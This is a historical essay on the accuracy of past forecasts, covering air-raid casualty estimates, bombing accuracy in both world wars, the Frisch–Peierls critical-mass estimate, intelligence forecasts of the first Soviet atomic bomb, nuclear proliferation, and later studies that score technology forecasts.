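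Titmuss defends the officials, although he shows the flaws in their arithmetic. He argues that they had a duty to prepare for the worst and could not have known that Germany would wait a year before bombing London. The Air Staff's experts knew that their figures were speculative, but officials in other departments later mistook these estimates of what was possible for fact.

The forecast also prompted precautions that saved lives, preventing some of the casualties it predicted. In the first five months of 1941, a ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties in the most crowded parts of the London region and only 2.9 where fewer than five people lived per acre, so moving people even a few miles out greatly reduced the danger. Air raids injured children at less than half the rate of women aged 15 to 64, which Titmuss attributes to evacuation.

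But evacuation and shelters cannot explain the whole difference. Even if they halved the casualty rate in large cities, the rate without them would have been 30 to 40 per ton, still well below the forecasts of 50 or 72. Evacuation and shelters explain even less of the errors in tonnage and pace. Titmuss blames part of the gap on uncritical use of old evidence and a lack of research into what bombs do, which the government had refused to fund.

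Overestimates can also do harm. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine "frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarrelled with Hitler. That fear was one reason Britain was cautious in the Munich crisis of September 1938, though ministers also worried about a weak army and a lack of allies. In *The Next War in the Air*, Holman calls the knock-out blow from the air a myth, but one with consequences, and finds that both pacifists and militarists had accepted it by the 1930s.

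### What British bombers claimed in 1918

The RAF also made forecasts about its own bombers and had some evidence to test those forecasts. In 1918 Major General Hugh Trenchard commanded the Independent Force, a group of British squadrons in France that bombed Germany. He reported that the effect of bombing on morale exceeded the material effect by 20 to 1. After the war he ran the RAF for ten years, while it fought to remain separate from the army and navy.

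In *Biplanes and Bombsights*, Williams (1999) compared the force's claims with German records and with ground surveys by British and American officers after the Armistice. He found 66 occasions on which British crews claimed to have hit a place where the Germans recorded no damage. On 38 others, bombs damaged a place that was neither the assigned target nor the one claimed, and an Air Ministry report of January 1920 still counted the damage as a success. Williams cites an estimate that all Allied bombing in 1918 did damage worth less than 0.1 percent of German war spending.

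Evidence about morale was no better. The Air Ministry relied on letters captured from prisoners and on reports from agents. The American surveyors concluded that bombing had not lowered German morale enough to hamper the army. Trenchard also had doubts, writing in his private diary that the bombing "does not affect the enemy as much as it affects our own people".

The American survey arrived too late to be included in the index of the official air service history, and a historian found it only in 1974. The RAF had seven volumes from its own surveyors, which described crews mistaking one town for another in the dark. Williams thinks the Air Ministry would have understood the limits of long-range bombing if it had studied its own files critically.

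### The Butt Report

British bomber crews were still missing their targets in 1941. David Butt, a civil servant, examined photographs that bombers had taken on about a hundred night raids in June and July. Of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in five under a full moon, one in fifteen under a new moon, and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's hazy and well-defended industrial region.

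Bombing was even less accurate than these figures suggest, because a circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles and Butt left out the crews who admitted they had not found the target. Later studies found that about half of the bombs the RAF aimed at its targets between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country. For two years the RAF had estimated the damage to German industry from crews' reports, much as Trenchard's staff had in 1918.

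Accuracy improved slowly. The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*, part of an official history, describes raids on German cities in April 1942 as just as bad as earlier ones. Specialist crews then began to mark targets with coloured flares, using new radio aids. The same history reports that on one later raid on the Ruhr, more than three-quarters of the photographs showed points within three miles of the target. Berlin lay beyond the range of the best radio aid, and on a raid there in 1943 only five of 468 photographs showed points within three miles of the aiming point. The bombs still did considerable damage, because Berlin was so large that a crew could miss by miles and hit another part of it. By then the RAF had chosen to attack whole cities, largely because it could not hit anything smaller at night.

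### The American plan

American airmen expected better results from bombing in daylight. According to the foreword to Griffith's *The Quest*, they believed that precise attacks on a few key industries would leave an enemy unable to supply its forces. They said much less than Douhet about civilian panic.

In August 1941, four officers wrote a plan known as AWPD-1 in nine days. They listed 154 targets in Germany, in industries such as electric power, transport, oil and aircraft. According to *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, they forecast that a small force could start operations in April 1942, and that a full offensive could start in April 1944 and would destroy all the targets by September. They asked for more than 63,000 aircraft and 2.1 million people, when the air force had ordered about 300 heavy bombers for the year.

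The planners forecast the timing of the build-up remarkably well. American heavy bombers first attacked from England in August 1942, and the offensive reached full strength in the spring of 1944. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the planners underestimated the number of aircraft needed, since the air force had bought more than 231,000 by the end of the war. But that total includes replacements for aircraft that crashed or wore out, so it does not measure the size of the force at any one time.

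The planners wrongly thought that heavily armed bombers flying high in close formation could defend themselves. On 14 October 1943, 291 American bombers set out for the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, and the Germans shot down 60. A force that loses a fifth of its aircraft on each raid has about a third left after five raids. The Americans suspended such deep raids until early 1944, when they had enough long-range fighters to escort the bombers.

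The planners also expected too much accuracy. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Allied commanders never systematically attacked German electric power, although the planners had ranked it high as a target, so that part of the forecast remains untested.

### What bombing achieved by 1945

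The bombing of Germany was a severe test of Douhet's theory. The Allies dropped roughly 1.35 million tons of bombs on the country, about nineteen times what Germany dropped on Britain. The American survey estimated that the bombs killed 300,000 civilians, injured 780,000 and made 7.5 million homeless. That is less than one death or injury per ton, though later estimates of the dead are higher. There was no uprising, and the surveyors found that although morale fell, people kept working as long as they had the means, partly because the police state gave them little choice.

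Douhet's American translator claimed in 1942 that events in Poland, the Netherlands and several other countries had proved Douhet right. The Netherlands is the translator's best example, because it surrendered in May 1940 after bombers burned the centre of Rotterdam and the Germans threatened to do the same to Utrecht. But German troops had already overrun much of the country, as they had in the other examples, so bombing alone did not cause the surrender.

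Casualty rates near the British multiplier were possible under some conditions. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, American bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo and killed at least 80,000 people, or close to 50 per ton. Tokyo's wooden houses burned quickly in a strong wind, and people had few good shelters. The July 1943 raids on Hamburg also started a firestorm, but about 9,000 tons of bombs killed some 37,000 people there, or about four per ton, roughly the rate in London.

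German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944 despite the bombing, so sceptics could point to rising output until 1944. But production might have risen further without the raids, and by 1944 Germany was using thousands of heavy guns and close to a million people to defend itself against them. In the first months of that year, American escort fighters also killed many of Germany's experienced pilots, which gave the Allies control of the air before they landed in Normandy.

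The clearest success was against oil. German synthetic-fuel plants made about 175,000 tons of aviation fuel a month before the main attacks began in May 1944, and about 5,000 by September. German aircraft stood idle for lack of fuel, and new pilots got very little training. Attacks on railways and canals then kept coal from reaching factories, and a smaller British survey concluded that this did the most damage to German industry.

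The American survey called Allied air power decisive in western Europe. Some of its sponsors had an interest in that verdict, because American air force leaders wanted independence from the army, but its evidence on fuel comes from German production records. The surveys could not settle how long the war would have lasted without the bombing, with Soviet armies advancing from the east and Allied armies from the west, and historians still disagree about it.

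Bombing therefore had a large strategic effect in the last year of the war, mostly through fuel, transport and the defeat of the German air force. This effect took years and far more bombs than Douhet had expected, and it did not come from civilian panic. In their introduction to a reprint of Douhet, the editors say he vastly overestimated what a ton of bombs could destroy, and they quote the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1953 that Douhet's ideas were more valid than they had been in his lifetime. By then a single atomic bomb could do the kind of damage Douhet had wrongly expected from twenty tons of ordinary bombs.

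## Forecasts about nuclear weapons

Scientists and novelists wrote about atomic weapons for more than thirty years before anyone found a nuclear reaction that could power one. After the United States used the bomb in 1945, governments tried to estimate how soon other countries would have it, and most of those estimates are easy to check. Forecasts of the bomb's strategic effect are much harder to judge, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since then.

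### Whether anyone could release atomic energy

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933 was narrower than popular versions suggest. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he was referring to anyone who claimed to be able to use it "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The physics blog Backreaction (2011) reprints a sentence from *Nature*'s report of the speech that lacks this condition and calls such hopes "the merest moonshine".

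Rutherford was thinking of machines that fired protons at a target. In January 1936 he said that only about one proton in 100 million split a lithium nucleus, a reaction that released some 17 million electron volts. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as the reactions gave back. He was right about these machines and less certain about other methods. In the same lecture he said that the neutron, which enters a nucleus easily because it has no electric charge, opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce slow neutrons in quantity with little energy, which is roughly what a chain reaction does.

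Other physicists disagreed about the prospects for atomic energy. Lev Landau, a Soviet theorist, said in 1934 that it would become practical if somebody found a reaction that started with neutrons and released more of them. Niels Bohr said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more distant practical atomic energy seemed. Landau's forecast was better because he named the discovery that would make atomic energy practical.

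H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which they destroy the world's great cities in the 1950s. He was right that atomic bombs were possible but wrong about how they would work, since his bombs speed up natural radioactive decay and go on exploding for days. The idea that atoms might be explosive came from scientists. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy had called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator, and Wells dedicated the novel to one of Soddy's books.

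Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, and in 1934 he applied for a British patent on a neutron chain reaction. He understood the principle but picked the wrong elements, first beryllium and later indium. By the end of December 1938 he had almost given up on the idea, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Fission, the reaction he needed, had been discovered days earlier. He cancelled the withdrawal request a month later.

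Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, made a less excusable error than Rutherford. According to Truman's memoirs, Leahy told him in 1945 that the bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Leahy later admitted, in a passage on the quotation site Quotewise, that his long experience with naval explosives had misled him. Rutherford spoke five years before fission was discovered, but Leahy spoke more than two years after Fermi's reactor had demonstrated a chain reaction, when the people building the bomb could have explained the physics to him.

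### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In early 1940 most physicists who had considered a uranium bomb thought it impractical, because a chain reaction would not run fast enough in ordinary uranium. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working at the University of Birmingham, asked what would happen in pure uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* gave the British government a numerical answer.

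By their figure, each fission releases 2.3 neutrons on average. In a small lump of metal, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another nucleus. If the radius doubles, the surface grows fourfold and the volume eightfold, so a smaller share escapes. At the critical radius, the surplus of new neutrons replaces those that escape, and a larger lump can explode.

To find this radius they needed the cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Nobody had measured it for fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, so they assumed 10⁻²³ square centimetres, or 10 barns. They also assumed that almost every collision caused fission. With a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the calculation runs as follows:

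Nuclei per cubic centimetre: 15 × 6.02 × 10²³ ÷ 235 ≈ 3.8 × 10²²

Average distance a neutron travels before a collision: 1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

Critical radius: 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 cm

Critical mass: (4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 g

*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) gives the correct figure for a bare sphere as about 46 kilograms, so Frisch and Peierls's estimate was about 77 times too low. Their main error was using too large a cross-section; the correct value is about 1.2 barns. The critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so correcting that alone would raise their answer to about 350 kilograms, more than seven times too high. Two other errors had pushed the estimate up: they used too low a density for uranium (the correct value is about 19 grams per cubic centimetre), and they ignored scattering, in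 which a neutron bounces off a nucleus and stays in the metal longer.

Historians of physics disagree about how avoidable this error was. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that 10 barns was a reasonable guess at the time, while *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) says it was twenty times the known value. The American physicist Merle Tuve had published a relevant measurement in a 1939 paper that Frisch and Peierls both knew. James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, remembered the measurement and realised that their estimate of the critical mass must be too low.

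The error also made the material for a bomb seem quicker to produce. The memorandum estimated that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, a 600-gram critical mass would take six days, but 46 kilograms would take about fifteen months. The proposed separation method also failed with the suggested uranium gas, and the British turned to a different method.

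But Frisch and Peierls were still right that a bomb was feasible. They had written that the only uncertainty was the critical size, and that a larger one would make the bomb harder to build. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls their analysis fundamentally sound. In 1941 the British MAUD committee, formed in response to the memorandum, reported that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. James Chadwick told American visitors that there was a 99 percent chance of an explosion with pure uranium-235.

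### When the Soviet Union would have the bomb

The MAUD committee thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, about a year and a half too early. Forecasts improved once the American factories were running. According to Notre Dame Magazine's *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson in 1944 that a bomb could be demonstrated before 1 August 1945. The first test took place on 16 July. Bush also warned that the American and British monopoly would last three or four years at most.

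Few later forecasters did as well on the second question. Most of the estimates in the table come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11–16 years late |
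| Irving Langmuir, chemist | Autumn 1945 | Spring 1948 | Over a year early |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 | About 2 years late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years late |
| CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | 1950–53 | 4 months to 4 years late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | Over a year late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 earliest | Nearly 4 years late |

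The CIA's estimates got worse as its analysts worked on them. In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviet Union would have a bomb before 1953 and thought one before 1951 almost impossible. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), sent to President Truman, gave mid-1950 as a "remotely possible" date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The agency repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Burr (2009) found another paper, dated 20 September, that still gave mid-1953 three days before Truman announced the Soviet explosion.

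Houghton writes in a doctoral dissertation that the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb in half the time American intelligence had predicted, which is true counting from 1945. But in July 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union probably needed another five years, and it needed less than fourteen months.

### Uranium, the American timetable and the calcium shipments

The analysts had no agents inside the Soviet project, so they estimated its progress from how much uranium the country had and how long each step had taken the United States. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor like the one Fermi started in December 1942. The Americans had needed about 31 months to go from that reactor to a bomb test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for the first Soviet test.

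The American timetable was a better guide to Soviet progress than Steury thinks. He considers American experience a poor guide because the Soviets had espionage, published information and German help, and knew that a bomb would work. But the first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and adding the American interval between first reactor and first test gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the Soviet test. Some of this accuracy was luck, since stolen designs sped up the Soviet project while war damage and poor ore slowed it down. Even with the wrong starting date, the timetable alone missed by only about five months.

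The forecast date was as late as 1953 mainly because analysts assumed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the known rich ore and restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Pre-war geological surveys showed little uranium in the Soviet Union. In the June 1947 report, analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, and concluded that they could not support a large programme.

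Evidence against this conclusion was already coming from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer reported that the works was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium this pure could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and no other use could explain such a quantity. Later in 1947 a source supplied papers for three railway wagons bound for a Soviet uranium plant, and CIA tests found that samples were suitable for uranium production.

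The shipments implied that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, they would have used up all the uranium in the CIA's estimate in about four years. The analysts kept the estimate and concluded that the programme was going badly, when they could have concluded that the estimate was wrong. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the Western surveys had missed. By July 1948 the CIA accepted that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could make, but didn't change its forecast of when they would have the first one.

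Steury suggests that the analysts, many of them physicists and engineers, trusted geological data more than reports from informants. A CIA scientist who worked on the problem blamed hubris. The subject also had low priority, since none of the office's roughly eighty estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt only with the Soviet bomb. The analysts knew exactly what pure calcium was for, although six years earlier the chemistry of uranium had been obscure to almost everyone outside the American project.

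The scientists at the University of Chicago who sent the Franck Report to Stimson in June 1945 had no better geological information than the CIA, but they reasoned better about uranium because they allowed for deposits that nobody had looked for. The Franck Report argued that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, was too likely to contain large deposits for the United States to rely on their absence. It said other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead.

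### Groves and the scientists

General Groves knew more about the bomb project than anyone else, but his forecast of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb was one of the worst. He estimated up to ten years in September 1945, five to twenty in October and fifteen to twenty in November. He thought Soviet industry could not manage the work. He also knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but he could not defend his estimate publicly with this figure because it was secret. According to War on the Rocks, Truman believed the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

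Physicists mostly gave shorter estimates, partly because they had met leading Soviet physicists before the war and respected them. Access to secrets doesn't fully explain the difference. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in April 1948 that a Soviet bomb was "a long time" away. Gordin also argues that the physicists were partly right by accident. Problems with uranium and industry slowed the Soviet project, as Groves expected, but Stalin could force an impoverished economy to put the bomb first.

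The British forecast of January 1951 was closer than the CIA's, but Britain's analysts did not have a much better method, because they also relied mainly on the supply of uranium.

Institutional interest may have produced another good forecast. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon*, summarising Gordin's book, credits the US Air Force with getting the date right. But Gordin points out that the Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, gained from predicting an early date, just as the Navy gained from predicting a late one. In July 1949 Air Force intelligence issued an assessment by several agencies that still gave mid-1953 as the date.

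Many people settled on a forecast of "five years" and kept repeating it as the years passed. Gordin explains that some meant the first test and others a stockpile or a bomber that could reach America. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie predicted more specifically that other powers would be able to make bombs "in quantity" within five to ten years. Burr dates Soviet production in quantity to 1953, seven years later, so Brodie was right.

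The estimate's vagueness helped the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, defend his agency. He told Congress in October 1949 that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months", measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimate. A senator then read out the date the estimate had given as most probable. Even measured from the earliest date, the forecast failed, because the Soviets had tested a bomb ten months before the CIA thought it remotely possible.

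### How many other countries would follow

In their 1946 article, Bethe and Seitz discussed France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland as well as the Soviet Union. They estimated that a determined country would need about five years to build a bomb. France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964, while Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland never did. This doesn't refute their estimate, which was about what a country could do if it tried. Forecasting proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, also requires predicting which governments will try.

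President John F. Kennedy made the best-known forecast of how many countries would have nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975, unless efforts to prevent this succeeded. By 1970 there were five acknowledged nuclear powers, and Israel probably had a weapon too. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so there were at most seven by 1975. Pakistan and North Korea followed, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

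Kennedy may have helped to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons that he predicted. In 1968 governments completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civil nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. The United States also offered allies military protection and pressed some of them to give up work on nuclear weapons. Taiwan and South Korea did so under this pressure in the 1970s, which is fairly direct evidence that prevention mattered. But many of the countries on the lists of the 1960s never started a serious weapons programme, so prevention can't explain the whole error.

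Moeed Yusuf reviewed six decades of predictions about the spread of nuclear weapons in *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), a Brookings Institution paper. He found that the weapons had spread more slowly than most experts expected, but that analysts had usually identified in advance the countries that did acquire them. The forecasts therefore helped identify likely candidates, though many of the countries they named never acquired the weapons.

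In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 with events over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This is better evidence of skill than any list of famous predictions, because forecasts recorded in advance as probabilities are harder to pick selectively afterwards. But most countries' nuclear intentions were much clearer in this period than in 1946 or 1963.

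Short-range forecasts could be accurate when analysts could see the preparations. In September 1964 the United States announced that China might soon test a bomb, and China tested one about two weeks later. American satellites had photographed the test site, but analysts in 1949 had nothing comparable for the Soviet Union.

### What the bomb would be used for, and how much damage it would do

Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939 that a uranium bomb carried into a port by ship might destroy the port, but that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. Six years later, bombers dropped both of the atomic bombs used against Japan. Frisch and Peierls suggested using the bomb to break through fortifications or exploding it underwater to attack a naval base, although they warned that the number of civilian deaths might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They also wrote that if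 Germany had the weapon, the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".

Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, reads this as anticipating the Cold War. It was the best forecast in the early documents of how nuclear weapons would be used, since their main use became threatening retaliation. Armies and navies later acquired atomic shells, depth charges and torpedoes, but nobody has used them in battle.

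Forecasts of nuclear weapons' direct effects were often reasonable for the size of the explosion but poor for the number of deaths. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a 4.7-kilogram sphere of uranium would release the energy of about 10,000 tons of TNT. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) notes that this was within about a factor of two of both wartime bombs. The agreement is partly luck. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tons but contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, so the forecast was roughly nine times too high per kilogram.

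Arthur Compton, a physicist who advised on the use of the atomic bomb, recalled that Oppenheimer expected it to kill about 20,000 people if it was dropped on a city. Oppenheimer assumed that people would take shelter. Few did at Hiroshima, because the all-clear had sounded and only a few aircraft were approaching. Between 70,000 and 140,000 people died by the end of 1945. British officials before the war, by contrast, had overestimated how many people ordinary bombs would kill.

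Frisch and Peierls also predicted that radioactive dust would kill everyone in a strip stretching several miles downwind. This did not happen in Japan, where both bombs exploded high in the air and most victims died from blast and burns. But in 1954 an American test near the ground at Bikini spread dangerous fallout for more than a hundred miles. Leahy, who had once dismissed the bomb, later overestimated its radiation, writing that the radiation killed more people than the explosive force did.

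### What the bomb would do to international politics

The MAUD committee's forecast of decisive results in the war is hard to score. Germany surrendered before any atomic bombs were ready. Japan surrendered within days of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had also declared war on it that same week, and historians disagree about how much each contributed to the surrender.

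The Franck Report opposed using the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating it first in an uninhabited place. It predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make international control of the bomb harder to agree. An arms race followed and international control failed, but this does not show that a demonstration would have led to a better result. In a talk published by Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin says the Soviets started bomb projects in 1940 and 1943 and began serious work in 1945. A demonstration would also have shown Stalin that the bomb worked, and he would have had similar reasons to want one.

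Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, thought in May 1945 that the bomb would make the Soviet Union "more manageable" in Europe. Over the next four years, while only the United States had the bomb, Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. He might have gone further without the American bomb, but he was still hard to manage.

Brodie's *The Absolute Weapon* contains the most influential strategic forecast. He thought an adequate defence was unlikely, and that having more bombs would not guarantee superiority over an opponent with enough to destroy one's cities. He concluded that armed forces, whose chief purpose had been to win wars, must now exist chiefly to prevent them, and could have almost no other useful purpose. The absence of a war between the nuclear superpowers fits his argument, but his last claim was too strong, because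 the United States fought long conventional wars in Korea and Vietnam.

It is also uncertain how much of the peace came from fear of retaliation. The United States did not use atomic bombs from the end of the war in 1945 until 1949, while it was the only country that had them, or later against North Korea and North Vietnam, which had none. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, gives Truman some credit for largely denying the military access to the weapons and ruling out their use. Deterrence and a growing reluctance to use the bomb could both have mattered, but we cannot tell from one sequence of events how much each contributed.

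### Forecasts of nuclear war

Several well-informed people expected nuclear war within their lifetimes. In 1950 Leahy called an atomic attack on the United States a "practical certainty", according to the newspaper report *A-BOMBING OF JAPAN WAS NEEDLESS*. He gave no date beyond "some day", so no number of years without such an attack can prove him wrong.

In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told American scientists that if the arms race continued and spread, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty. China tested a bomb in 1964, but the other nuclear states he predicted did not appear, so his condition that the arms race spread was only partly met. Ordinary explosives in American nuclear bombs went off in aircraft crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968,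 scattering plutonium, but Snow clearly meant nuclear explosions, and there were none outside tests.

Snow's claim of certainty was therefore wrong, or at least unsupported, if the arms race he feared took place. Had he forecast a 50 percent chance instead, one quiet decade would not have been surprising.

The same reasoning applies to the whole period since Nagasaki. If the chance of nuclear war is the same each year, the chance of eighty years without one is 92 percent at an annual risk of 0.1 percent, 45 percent at 1 percent, 20 percent at 2 percent, and less than 2 percent at 5 percent. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore strong evidence against a constant risk of 5 percent, but they favour 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only about two to one (0.92 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2).

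The risk has not been constant. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser, reported that Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. Those odds made peace at least as likely as war, so the peaceful outcome is weak evidence about whether Kennedy was right. Accounts of close calls add some evidence. By one account, the captain of a Soviet submarine off Cuba wanted to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer helped to dissuade him. This episode could support a high estimate of the risk, because a launch seemed near, or a lower one, because someone stopped it.

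Other forecasts have never been tested. Nobody knows whether two nuclear states could fight with a few small nuclear weapons and then stop, how many people a large nuclear war would kill, or whether a world with twenty nuclear powers would have gone to war. Kennedy thought such a world would be extremely dangerous, and the fact that it never came about is no evidence that he was wrong.

Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if certain events had gone differently, to see how much the scores depended on how history happened to turn out. The specialists' advantage over the generalists would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then.

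## Studies that score many old forecasts together

The earlier sections mostly cover forecasts that historians had already found interesting. A few researchers have instead collected dozens or hundreds of old forecasts and calculated a hit rate. This reduces selection bias, but the hit rates range from 3 to 89 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each researcher counted as a hit.

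### Technical changes and their effects

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions about technology in general with what had happened by the 1970s. The predictions were made in roughly the same period as the military forecasts in the earlier sections. Fewer than half of the predictions he studied had come true or were on the way to coming true. This standard was lenient, because it gave each prediction at least 36 years and counted some that had not yet come true.

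Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than they predicted technical change. This is the best statistical support for a pattern in the history of aircraft and radio, where people who rightly expected a device to work often misjudged how it would affect a war.

Forecasters' general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and their knowledge of the particular field was not related to it at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so sceptics as a group had no advantage over enthusiasts. These are averages, so officers such as Dickson may still have learned something useful by flying in manoeuvres.

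The historian Jill Lepore formed a similar impression from a book of forecasts for 2018 that the Foreign Policy Association published in 1968. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes her conclusion that inventors had produced most of the machines people expected, but that most of them had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". This was her judgement as a reader, and she did not count correct and incorrect forecasts.

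### Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel rate the forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the panel's eight experts scored each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one, with 3 meaning "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard.

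Averaging the experts' scores can give odd results. If five experts score a forecast 2 and three score it 3, the average is about 2.4 and the forecast fails, although most of the panel thought it had come true. If four score it 1 and four score it 3, the average is 2 and the forecast passes, although only half the panel thought it had come true.

The experts gave some of their highest ratings to the forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and business use of computers, and some of their lowest to those of human hibernation and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including defence. About 80 percent of those in computers and communications were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. He thought this was because computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper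 in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Kahn and Wiener also roughly stated their confidence, writing that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations by 2000, which would make them hugely overconfident. He supports this reading with a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener gave odds between one to five and five to one. Five-to-one odds mean a probability of about 83 percent, so the items on the first list should have been more likely than that. But Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Experts avoid this kind of dispute when they record a separate probability for each question, as Tetlock's did for nuclear proliferation.

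### A Pentagon study of forecast dates

The US Department of Defense paid a consultancy, the Tauri Group, to check old technology forecasts and find out which kinds to trust. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first project checked 310 forecasts. An extension in 2012 drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. The analysts judged 2,092 of these specific enough to assess and checked 1,055 of them against later evidence. They reached no verdict on the other half, so the hit rate will be too high if successes are easier to document than failures.

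In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast, including its subject and method, and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts, such as those that extended a measured trend, were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But the events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

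They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This conflicts with Muehlhauser's impression that futurists expect events too early, though many of these forecasters were not futurists.

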